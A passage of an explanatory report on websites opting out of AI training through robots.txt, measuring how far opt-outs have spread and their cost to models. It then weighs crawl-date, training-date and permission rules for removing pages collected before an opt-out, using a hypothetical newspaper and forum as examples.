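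Tests such as SimpleQA Verified are run without search because they measure what a model remembers, so they can overstate what users of a chatbot with search would lose. Search doesn't help if the publisher blocks it too, if the article has gone offline, or if someone runs a model such as Apertus on a computer without an internet connection. The model also has to use search when it needs to. Neither the Apertus reports nor Fan and colleagues' experiments measured how much of the data compliance gap search would close.

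## Would the cost rise if more websites opted out?

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of the opt-outs in force in January 2025 and left open whether the data compliance gap would widen as more sites opted out. It could well widen in subjects that depend on a few large sites. Models' general ability is less at risk, because removing several times as much text would still leave developers with plenty of ordinary text.

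### How fast opt-outs have spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced the early growth in opt-outs, using monthly snapshots of robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. The snapshots came from websites whose text is in the C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma datasets. The study counted a site's text as restricted if the site fully blocked at least one crawler run by an AI developer or web archive on the study's list.

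The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from restricted sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Large sites added restrictions fastest. In C4, restrictions covered at least 5% of all tokens but at least 28% of those from the biggest and most actively maintained sites. Sites also blocked some companies' crawlers more than others. Within that top group, sites with 25.9% of the tokens blocked OpenAI, while sites with 4.1% blocked Meta.

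Terms of service restricted an estimated 45% of C4, give or take about 15 percentage points. Many of these terms ban automated copying in general without mentioning AI. A developer who treated them as opt-outs would remove roughly nine times as much of C4 as one who followed only robots.txt.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt restrictions would cover another 2–4% of tokens by April 2025, for a total of 7–11%. The 8% that Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu falls within that range, although the two studies used different corpora and crawler lists.

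Newer counts cover websites, not tokens. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited sites in August and September 2025. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, from a company that sells web-scraping tools, covers 11,100 popular sites in September 2026. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, looked at news sites with good ratings for accuracy. The figures are percentages of sites that block each crawler:

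| Crawler | Top million sites, 2025 | 11,100 popular sites, 2026 | Reputable news sites, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 10.6 | 8.4 | 52.5 |
| CCBot | 9.5 | 7.3 | 48.3 |
| ClaudeBot | 9.1 | 6.3 | 42.2 |
| Google-Extended | 8.9 | 5.6 | 43.7 |

The lower figures for 2026 don't show a decline, because Zyte counted only rules that name the crawler, while the 2025 figures appear to include sites that block every crawler at once. Zyte separately puts the share of sites that block every crawler at 27.2%. This is surprisingly high, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 13.4% of the 100,000 most visited sites blocked GPTBot by any rule. Sites that have long blocked every crawler have few pages in the archive to remove anyway.

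How often websites block AI crawlers depends heavily on the kind of site. Zyte found that 64% of newspapers have a rule blocking at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 30% of entertainment sites and 2–3% of transport companies and utilities. Software startups also seldom block them. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startups on October 7, 2026. Only 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, and 82% mentioned no AI crawler. Startups want people to find their websites, which contain mostly marketing and documentation.

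### Signs of a plateau among newspapers

Archived robots.txt files show that most reputable news sites that block AI crawlers began within a few months. The share that blocked at least one rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024, then took until May 2025 to approach 60%. The pattern differs by crawler:

| Date | GPTBot (%) | CCBot (%) | ClaudeBot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3 | 4.8 | Not in top ten |
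| January 2024 | 45.1 | 32.8 | Not in top ten |
| May 2024 | 52.8 | 40.6 | 6.5 |
| September 2024 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 17.2 |
| January 2025 | 52.0 | 47.9 | 38.0 |
| May 2025 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 42.2 |

The share of sites blocking GPTBot stopped growing in May 2024, while the share blocking ClaudeBot rose more than sixfold over the following year. Much of the later growth in blocking therefore probably came from publishers that already blocked one crawler and added others. These additions don't affect the Swiss filter, which treats a site as opted out if it blocks even one crawler. The number of sites it counts as opted out can grow only if sites that block no crawlers start doing so.

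### One new line removes every past year

Suppose a medical encyclopedia has supplied 100 million tokens a year since 2013 and blocks CCBot at the end of 2026. A developer who applies opt-outs only to new crawls keeps the 1.4 billion tokens already collected and misses about 100 million in 2027, while one who also removes old copies loses all 1.4 billion from the next corpus.

The number of sites that opt out is thus a poor guide to the amount of text lost. Among the 50 domains that lost the most documents from FineWeb-Edu, nine medical sites had supplied about 10 billion tokens, while ten news sites, including the BBC, the Guardian and the New York Times, had supplied about 1 billion. If another site the size of the average medical site in this group opted out, the corpus would lose slightly more text than it lost from all ten news sites.

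Ten billion tokens is still only 0.2% of FineWeb-Edu. The Chinchilla formula, which predicts a model's average loss from the amount of training text, gives small effects even for much bigger removals. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

| Share of tokens removed | Example | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | FineWeb-Edu in January 2025 | 0.002 |
| 20% | A hypothetical larger wave of opt-outs | 0.005 |
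| 45% | Terms of service in C4 treated as opt-outs | 0.015 |

Because the formula does not account for rare facts, any large further drop in model quality would more likely come from losing specialist text, such as most of the detailed text on one disease, than from having less text overall.

If the encyclopedia deletes the line a year later, all its old pages qualify again for the next corpus. Developers notice an opt-out or its reversal only when they download robots.txt again. The makers of Apertus 1.5 reused a list that was about a year and a half old. A developer who updates such a list applies all the opt-outs made in the meantime at once.

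### Do reliable sites block more than unreliable ones?

News sites with better ratings for factual reporting were more likely to disallow GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets against ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses news sites by hand. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low.

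Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar contrast, mentioned earlier, between reputable sites (60.0%) and misinformation sites (9.1%). Those percentages leave out sites with no robots.txt, which are more common among misinformation sites. Across all working sites, the figures are about 58% and 7%. Both studies used the same rating organisation, which covers mainly English-language sites, so any bias in its judgments affects both.

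Popularity doesn't fully explain the difference. Of the 14 misinformation sites that ranked among the 10,000 most popular domains and still worked, ten did not fully block any AI crawler. The difference is more likely because established newspapers have articles to license and staff who follow the subject.

Suppose 90% of a corpus's news text comes from reputable sites and 10% from misinformation sites, and that the sites that opt out are of average size. If a filter removes 60% of the reputable text and 9% of the misinformation, misinformation doubles to about 20% of the remaining news text. The amount of misinformation falls slightly, but the model is trained on less reporting that contradicts it. Articles republished on other sites would reduce the effect, and a developer could counter it by giving reliable sources more weight or removing unreliable ones.

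Some misinformation sites block AI crawlers without disallowing them in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. A filter based on robots.txt keeps the old pages of misinformation sites that refuse crawlers only in this way, so the remaining text has a larger share from misinformation sites than it would if the filter followed the owners' actual choices.

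Training corpora have already changed somewhat. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 and 2025 and found that the share from highly factual news sources had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from sites with strongly partisan audiences had risen by 12%. They don't claim that opt-outs caused this. The share of FineWeb that an automatic classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, but the classifier rates how useful a text looks for teaching, not whether it is true.

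### Old articles removed, new articles never collected

When a website opts out, a developer can lose both old articles, which it removes from its corpus, and new articles, which the crawler never collects. The Northport Gazette's own copies of articles it has published since August 2023 are missing from every corpus built from Common Crawl, whether or not the developer filters the corpus.

Fan and colleagues' experiments measure almost only the effect of removing old text. Only their non-compliant corpus contains the Gazette's articles from before the block, and neither corpus contains its later ones. The main exception is text from sites that block another company's crawler but still admit CCBot. Their extra run without news sites, which left average scores unchanged, also removed only text that CCBot had collected. A data compliance gap of zero therefore would not mean that opt-outs have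 no effect on model quality.

The changes in FineWeb between 2020 and 2025 partly reflect the loss of new text, because Hugging Face did not remove old copies of opted-out sites. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not train models, so they can't say how much the loss affects model quality. To find out, researchers could license recent articles from publishers that block CCBot, train one model with them and one without, and test both on events since the blocks began.

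The loss of new articles grows every month even if no other site opts out. As a result, the measured gap could shrink while the real loss in model quality grows. For example, sites that blocked CCBot in 2023 would hardly appear in a corpus built entirely from 2026 crawls. An opt-out filter would remove little of their text, so the filtered and unfiltered versions would be nearly identical, but both would lack three years of those sites' reporting.

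Applying opt-outs to past content would remove a much larger share of older text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that blocked CCBot by August 2025. They sampled only pages from the million most visited sites, where blocks are more common, while Fan and colleagues' 8% is a share of the entire corpus, so the difference between the two figures doesn't mean that the loss grew that much in seven months.

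Longpre and colleagues warned that restrictions would make training data older and less representative. The effect depends on whether developers also remove the copies they already have. A developer who keeps them has good newspaper coverage up to 2023 and much less afterwards, so the model may answer questions about the politics of 2019 better than questions about 2026. If the developer removes them, the same kinds of sources are missing from every year, which avoids a sudden break in coverage but loses more text.

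### What could speed up or slow down opt-outs

Hosting networks can change the crawler settings of many sites at once. On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare introduced separate settings for search, agent and training crawlers (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search.

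Until recently, a site could block AI crawlers in its firewall without showing this in robots.txt. In August, Cloudflare announced a feature that automatically writes a customer's settings into robots.txt (*Say it once*, 2026). Cloudflare adds new crawlers to the list over time, and domains funded by advertising now refuse training by default (Rijo, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, 2026). Once the rule appears in robots.txt, a filter will also remove the site's old pages. The amount of text removed could therefore jump because a network changed its software, even if no site owner changed their mind.

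Cloudflare puts comment markers around the lines it writes, so a developer could treat those lines differently from rules an owner wrote by hand. Such lines may still be rare on some kinds of site. Mehri and colleagues found Cloudflare's markers in only one of the 496 startup files they could read.

Site owners also have an economic motive to block AI crawlers, which send them few visitors relative to the pages they fetch. According to Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, quoted in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a website, compared with about 1,700 for OpenAI's crawler and about 73,000 for Anthropic's.

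On the other hand, publishers may fear losing readers. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers. They compared publishers that blocked at different times and estimated that weekly visits fell by 7% within six weeks of a block. A panel of human readers showed a similar drop, but with more uncertainty. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

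The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned these publishers less often. That is doubtful for blocks on training crawlers, because a trained model keeps giving much the same answers. Blocks on crawlers that fetch pages for live answers could have a quick effect, as could some other change at the same publishers. The researchers' estimate also covers only the period before May 2024, when chatbots sent few visitors to news sites.

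If this fear has kept publishers from opting out, it should matter less once they can refuse training and stay in search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes such an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the training preference token lets a site refuse training while still allowing the crawler to visit. Site owners give up less by opting out under either one, so more of them may do it.

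The token could also change which text is missing from training data. If sites replaced their CCBot blocks with the token, Common Crawl would start collecting their new articles again, and each AI developer would have to decide whether to exclude those articles.

Licensing deals can encourage more websites to opt out while giving paying companies access to the blocked text. A publisher that hopes to sell its archive has a reason to block everyone who hasn't paid, and one that has sold it to OpenAI may keep blocking other companies. A university team that filters by robots.txt then loses text that OpenAI can still use. With more licensing, further opt-outs could therefore have little effect on the largest companies' models and mostly reduce model quality for developers who can't afford licenses.

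## Is it justified to remove content collected before the opt-out?

Retroactive removal seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly, though it may remove some specialist knowledge. This doesn't determine whether developers owe it to websites. People disagree mainly about whether developers should follow the wishes that applied when they collected the content or those stated later, and about who is entitled to state them.

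### Three rules for old pages

Under a crawl-date rule, developers follow the wishes a site had stated when the crawler copied the page. Common Crawl and the IETF's draft standard for AI preferences both take this approach. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, most makers of training corpora check for opt-outs only at crawl time, if they check at all.

Under a training-date rule, developers check sites' opt-outs again before they build each new model. Nottingham (2024), in *Considerations for AI Opt-Out*, proposed that a site's policy should apply to its content "at model creation time, regardless of when it was obtained". He expected existing models to need an exemption or a transition period. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, points out that developers can commit to checking robots.txt again when they train. The makers of Apertus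 did so and called the method "robots.txt with hindsight".

Under a permission rule, developers need the owner's agreement whether or not the site has opted out. Digital Content Next takes this view in its letter to Common Crawl. The Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright holders, calls asking first "the correct and legal approach" in *Why AI Opt-Out Systems Don’t Work*. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) argue that an opt-out system amounts to "opt-in by default" and propose letting rights holders set conditions for each kind of use.

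The rules give different results for a model trained in 2027:

| Page | Crawl-date rule | Training-date rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in 2016; the site has refused AI training since 2023 | Keep | Remove | Remove unless licensed |
| Copied in 2016; the site has never refused | Keep | Keep | Remove unless licensed |
| Copied in 2025 despite a refusal that the site has since withdrawn | Remove | Keep | Remove unless licensed |

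Both sides have money at stake. Publishers want to sell licences, and Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music catalogue. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023, though Common Crawl says donors have no control over what it collects or removes.

Some people think a site's wishes should not bind anyone. Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, wants robots.txt to remain voluntary. In *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law* (2025), he urged the IETF to leave AI out of the standard. Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl told The Atlantic that "the robots are people too" and suggested they should be able to read for free.

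The Northport Gazette is a simple case because the newspaper runs its own website and, we assume, owns its articles. A harder case is an imaginary forum called Slipway, where boat owners have exchanged repair advice since 2009. Users wrote nearly everything on the site, but the company that runs it blocked GPTBot and CCBot in 2024 without asking them.

### Was silence consent?

In 2016, the Gazette left its site open to readers and search engines, but it did not agree to AI training, and nobody had asked it about language models. Supporters of removal conclude that developers can't treat its silence as permission, and that its block in August 2023 is the first evidence of what it wants.

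Many other sites seem to have changed their rules after Common Crawl copied them. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a collection of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, and found Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, named in 353,000 robots.txt files. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so the researchers suggest that these owners were withdrawing consent after the crawl. That is plausible, but the files don't show whether the owners meant to withdraw consent for old copies or only to stop future crawling.

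Low use of opt-outs is also weak evidence that owners agree to training. In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex (2024) cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% of whom said AI developers must ask permission. Yet when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal, only 10% did. He thinks most people don't realise they can refuse, and mentions teachers on the course website Udemy who heard about an opt-out only after the deadline passed.

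The two figures come from different groups, and some AudioSparx members may have stayed in because they hoped to earn money. People who want to be asked can also still say yes. But the comparison shows that a developer can't safely assume that people who don't opt out have agreed.

This argument would require removing more content than the training-date rule does. The owner of a gardening blog that closed in 2018 was as silent about AI as the Gazette was in 2016, and can no longer edit the blog's robots.txt. If the Gazette's silence wasn't consent, the blog owner's wasn't either, and the developer needs permission from both. Anyone who wants to remove the Gazette's articles but keep the blog has to explain why the blog owner's silence counts as permission today.

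The usual answer is that owners now know about AI training and have a simple way to refuse it. This is true of large publishers but doubtful for small ones. University of Cambridge academics warn in *Forcing UK creatives to ‘opt out’ of AI training* (2025) that opt-outs put an unfair burden on new artists and writers who lack the skills and resources to use them. The answer fails completely for the closed blog. The training-date rule is therefore a compromise in which developers respect owners' objections but can use everything else without asking.

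Slipway's users didn't say in 2009 whether their content could be used for AI training, and most still haven't. The 2024 robots.txt block shows what the company wants. If the users' silence isn't consent, someone should ask them, because their wishes can't be learned by filtering on robots.txt.

### Is each new model a new use?

A developer that trains a model in 2027 makes a new decision, four years after the Gazette published its refusal, so the training-date rule doesn't require anyone to undo an earlier one. Nottingham contrasts AI training with web search. A search engine needs the current version of a page, but an AI developer can reuse an old copy in new models indefinitely. If only the wishes on the crawl date count, the Gazette can never keep its articles from 2014 to 2023 out of new models.

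Defenders of the crawl-date rule can reply that a later use doesn't always need new permission. A historian who saved an article in 2016 can read it again in 2027 without asking the newspaper. Much of the disagreement is about whether training is more like rereading a saved article or printing a new edition of it.

The comparison with reading is stronger when a model learns general patterns of language from millions of pages than when it can reproduce an article or replace a visit to the newspaper's site. Training also differs from reading in scale, since one training run can serve millions of users, some of whom might otherwise have read the Gazette.

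A training-date rule must also define what counts as a new model. Otherwise a developer could take an old model trained on the Gazette, train it further on filtered text and call the result compliant. Newton-Rex describes a similar gap with synthetic data, and writes that no opt-out scheme has led a company to recreate such data from scratch.

### Does a low cost create a duty?

Fan and colleagues recommend that developers follow robots.txt because their experiments suggest that models trained without the opted-out text can still be capable. If leaving out the Gazette barely weakens a model, the developer has little justification for keeping it.

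If removing the articles barely reduces model quality, the developer has less excuse for keeping them, but that doesn't show that the developer owes the newspaper anything. The argument for removal therefore also needs the points about silence and new uses.

A duty to remove content that depends on how much removal would harm the model also protects publishers least when their work is most valuable. If larger experiments showed that models became much worse at medicine without the major medical sites, developers would have a better excuse for keeping those sites' pages, even though their publishers would have the most to sell.

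Nottingham's argument applies even if 90% of sites opt out, which could make it difficult to build a new model legally in Europe. If that many owners refused when they had a real choice, he asked, "shouldn't their rights be honoured?" Society would then have to decide whether it valued copyright or language models more.

When a developer loses little by removing a publisher's content, the publisher may also gain little from the removal. Skrenta told The Atlantic, "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." If he is right, the Gazette gains little bargaining power by withholding its archive. He is wrong about the harbour plan, which only the Gazette reported, and he may be wrong about Slipway, where one user might have written the only description of how to repair an unusual engine. The newspaper may also want control over its work regardless of its value to others.

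### The comparison with data protection law

Article 7 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, but the company can no longer rely on that consent. Under Article 17, the person can then have the data erased, unless the company has another legal ground for using it or an exception applies.

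This approach, applied by analogy to the Gazette, gives much the same result as the training-date rule. Neither Common Crawl, which copied the articles in 2016, nor the developers who trained on them before August 2023 did anything wrong. After that date, a developer would need some other justification to train a new model on them. Spawning uses the same reasoning to argue for checks at training time.

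The analogy is imperfect. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so the Gazette can't use it to control its articles. Also, people can only withdraw consent they have given, and the GDPR doesn't count silence or inactivity as consent. A strict comparison would therefore favour the permission rule.

The right to object in Article 21 may be a closer match. A company with a "legitimate interest" in using personal data can sometimes do so without consent. If a person objects, the company must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Like a website's opt-out, an objection can come from someone who never agreed to the use.

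Under the GDPR, storing personal data counts as processing it, so a person's erasure request can apply to an archive as well as to a new model. But the right to erasure has exceptions for archiving in the public interest and for scientific or historical research, where erasure would seriously impair that work. A similar law for web pages could stop new commercial training while still letting a research archive keep its copies.

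In Slipway's case, the comparison is a reason not to rely on robots.txt, because data protection rights belong to the person the data is about. A user could ask for the removal of a post about her health even if Slipway allowed every crawler. If Slipway blocks crawlers, it isn't exercising her rights on her behalf.

### Developers relied on the old rules

Developers can object that they followed the rules in force at the time. They spent money on cleaning and testing corpora that they had good reason to think they could use. Researchers also need stable corpora, because they can't repeat an experiment exactly if the text changes with every edit to a robots.txt file.

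This is a good reason not to punish anyone for the original copying and to exempt finished models, but a weaker reason to use the Gazette's articles again. The Gazette used robots.txt to set which pages crawlers could fetch, and it never promised to keep those permissions the same. The developer can keep almost all of its work, since the filter only drops pages from a list of addresses. Researchers can keep the old version of the corpus to check earlier results and use the filtered version for new models.

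The developer's reliance on earlier permission deserves more weight for recent pages. If a publisher knew about AI training, allowed CCBot until 2026, and then changed its mind a week before a training run, the developer could fairly complain about having to restart its preparations. A fixed cutoff date for opt-outs shortly before training would solve this problem. An old opt-out list like the one used for Apertus 1.5 is harder to defend, because the developers could have updated it.

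The argument from reliance would be strongest if Slipway's users had posted under a Creative Commons licence, as Stack Exchange users do. Neither the author nor the company that runs the website can revoke such a licence for people who follow its terms. Developers would still have to follow those terms, including crediting the author, and it is unclear how a language model could do that.

### What does a block mean?

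A robots.txt block may have nothing to do with AI training. Kahle says technical staff often add one to deal with a temporary problem and never remove it. He cites a block on public-domain material at the Library of Congress. A deputy librarian told him the block didn't reflect library policy, but could not get it removed. Longpre and colleagues list copyright, privacy and the wish to earn money from data among the possible motives for restrictions.

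Server load is another common motive for opting out. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes new standards for blocking crawlers, but in an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, she accepts that AI bots can slow websites down or take them offline. A stored copy puts no load on the website. If Slipway blocked crawlers only because they overloaded its server, it has given developers no reason to discard its old pages.

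The Gazette's block is much clearer because it named an AI company's crawler. A developer can reduce mistakes by counting only rules that name AI crawlers or AI training as opt-outs, and ignoring general blocks on all crawlers.

An opt-out may not reflect what a website's owner wants if a software company wrote the rule. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Marcin Lawenda examined 3.4 million websites in five European countries in October 2026. He found that default settings at platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. Shoptet, an online shop platform, accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on his Czech list.

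Shoptet's opt-out is also very recent. Lawenda looked up 25 of its shops in Common Crawl's archive and found that, between August and September 2026, 23 of them gained a line opting out of AI training, apparently through a single software update. If a developer applied that line to all past years, one company's update would remove thousands of shops' old pages from the training data. Shop owners can change the setting, but Lawenda doesn't know how many are aware of it.

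Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" and notes that when a platform writes no refusal, its shops stay in the training data without their owners having made a decision either. He found that when owners have to switch on an opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% of a platform's sites have one. A default refusal may therefore protect many owners who would object if asked.

Wrongly removing content is easier to fix than wrongly keeping it, which favours removal in doubtful cases as long as the owner is still around to correct a mistake. If a developer removes Slipway's content by mistake, the company can edit its robots.txt and return to the next corpus. But nobody can cleanly remove the Gazette's articles from a model that has already been trained on them.

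### Who speaks for the page?

Robots.txt gives control to whoever runs the website. Nottingham, who supports the training-date rule, considers this a serious problem. He writes that Meta, "not you", decides whether your photos on Facebook can be used for AI. Kahle says the file gives platforms "inappropriate power". Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) notes that the term "AI preferences" extends the choice from rights holders to "contentholders".

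The Gazette decides whether to opt out its own content, while Slipway decides for its users. A user who wants her repair guide to help as many people as possible cannot overrule the company's block. If Slipway had instead allowed every crawler, a user who objects to AI training could not have opted out.

Forum operators can also have their own reasons for refusing. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for using its users' posts without permission. PPC Land reports that Reddit called this "commercial exploitation" of content worth tens of billions of dollars. Reddit has sold Google and OpenAI access to the same posts, so it evidently doesn't object to AI training itself. A developer that removes Reddit's pages protects Reddit's ability to sell its users' posts, which the users may or may not want.

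Supporters of removal can answer that an operator's refusal is better evidence than none. The company that runs Slipway knows its users, may have promised to look after their posts, and is the only party a developer can easily consult. This is a reasonable argument for following the block until a better system exists. Keller describes alternatives that attach the refusal to a single work instead of a web address, so authors can decide for themselves. These suit images and books much better than forum posts, and he notes that owners would struggle to embed refusals in works they have already published.

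#### When a domain changes hands

For years, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine applied a site's current robots.txt retroactively to all past copies. If a business closed and the next owner of the domain blocked crawlers, the old website disappeared from public view. Internet Archive's *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017) reports almost daily complaints about such cases.

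One reader who replied to the announcement had let a domain expire, and a speculator bought it and added a robots.txt file. The reader could then no longer see the website he had made in the archive. Another reader asked the archive to follow the rules in force when it copied each page, which is the crawl-date rule.

By April 2017, the Internet Archive had stopped following robots.txt on American government and military websites and planned to extend the change. Mark Graham wrote in the announcement that owners could still request removal by email. Handling emails takes more work than applying an automatic rule, but a person can check whether the requester owns the old material.

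One reader, who had told robots not to archive his sites, objected that under the new policy the Internet Archive might make old copies public after hiding them for years. So dropping a retroactive rule can also upset people who relied on it.

Wrongly removing a dead newspaper from a training corpus does less harm than removing it from the Wayback Machine, because the model becomes slightly less informed but readers can still find the newspaper in an archive. Developers should still avoid this mistake where they can, for example by checking when a large domain last changed owners and applying the new owner's rules only from that date.

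### Copies that removal doesn't reach

Removal never covers every copy. Its opponents say this makes it pointless, while Newton-Rex says developers should ask for permission instead of relying on opt-outs, which he considers pointless for the same reason. He lists more than ten services and websites where he has published his own music and writing, and says he has probably forgotten others.

Removal would still take out the stories that only the Gazette reported, which are its most distinctive work. And a developer that stops using the copies it took from the Gazette has done what the newspaper asked, even if it later finds the same text on a blog.

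A better reason to doubt removal is that old models stay in use. Newton-Rex notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and still offered it in November 2024. Nobody can take back an open model that people have already downloaded. Removal takes effect only as developers replace old models with new ones. It still matters to a publisher, because people tend to move to newer models, but the publisher can't control how long that takes.

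### Developers who comply and developers who don't

A developer that removes old pages may lose ground to competitors that keep them. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Lisa Macpherson of Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons warn that if large AI companies sign exclusive deals and publishers shut everyone else out, the commons could close "for even the most beneficial uses". They also cite a report that 30% of web scrapes violate robots.txt.

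Open projects are especially exposed to complaints because anyone can inspect their data, as with the Apertus corpus, while outsiders can't inspect the data behind most commercial models. If only open projects removed old pages, the Gazette would benefit little, and the most secretive developers would gain an advantage.

The small measured losses in model quality make this handicap less serious for general models. One AI vendor at the 2024 workshop said there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many sites opted out (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2025, *IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report*). The handicap could be larger for a developer of medical models.

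Unfair competition is a reason to apply the rule to every developer. It would excuse an individual developer only if complying would put that developer out of business and gain the Gazette nothing. A common rule would need checks, such as inspections of training data, because developers who quietly broke a voluntary promise would gain an advantage over those who kept it.

Even a rule that applied to every developer could favour established companies, because they could go on using models trained before the opt-outs while newcomers had to start without the same pages. Nottingham's transition period would make the rule easier to introduce but preserve this advantage. One solution would be to end the exemption for old models after a few years, so that everyone worked under the same restrictions. In Slipway's case, the advantage may go to developers that can pay, since the company could license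 its users' posts to large developers and go on refusing a university.

### Deleting from an archive and leaving out of a corpus

The strongest argument against removal is that it would harm archives. Common Crawl says researchers use its collection to study misinformation, languages and public health. Noble argues that the proposed web standards would give site owners "veto power" over archiving, journalism and research into government. Deleting the Gazette's old pages would affect all these uses, even though the newspaper objected only to AI.

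Leaving the same pages out of a training corpus affects none of them, so the case for exclusion can succeed where the case for deletion fails:

| Old page | Leave it out of a new training corpus? | Delete it from Common Crawl's archive? |
|---|---|---|
| The Gazette's free article on the harbour plan | Yes. The owner has clearly refused, and people can still read the article. | Probably not. Researchers would lose it, and the newspaper's objection is to AI. |
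| A Gazette article meant only for subscribers | Yes, for the same reason. | The case is stronger. Anyone can read in the archive what the newspaper sells. |
| A repair guide on Slipway | Uncertain. The company refused, but the author may not mind. | No. The author hasn't asked, and the archive may hold the only copy if the forum closes. |
| A Slipway post about the author's illness, which she wants removed | Yes. The refusal comes from the author. | Usually yes. She wants to stop people from reading it, and exclusion from a corpus doesn't do that. |

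Publishers still have a practical reason to demand deletion. Exclusion works only if every developer that downloads the archive checks for refusals, and Common Crawl doesn't require them to. Digital Content Next could ask Common Crawl to remove its members' pages instead of spending years pursuing individual developers. Deletion would at least stop new developers from getting the articles from the archive.

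This argument is serious because Common Crawl helps AI developers. Its staff have co-written papers on training data, PPC Land reports, and it hosts several AI training datasets, including one for Nvidia. An archive that supplies AI companies deserves less of the deference people give a library. Skrenta told The Atlantic, "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves," and rejects any duty to supervise the archive's users.

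Common Crawl could address much of the publishers' concern without deleting the historical record by moving opted-out pages into a separate collection, open only to researchers who agree not to train generative models on them. This would require much of the same work on the files as deletion, plus staff to check applications. It would also end the foundation's policy of giving everyone the same data, and small research groups might find the application process a burden. But historians could still read the Gazette's report on the harbour plan, and AI companies would have to agree not to train generative models on it before they could download it from Common Crawl.
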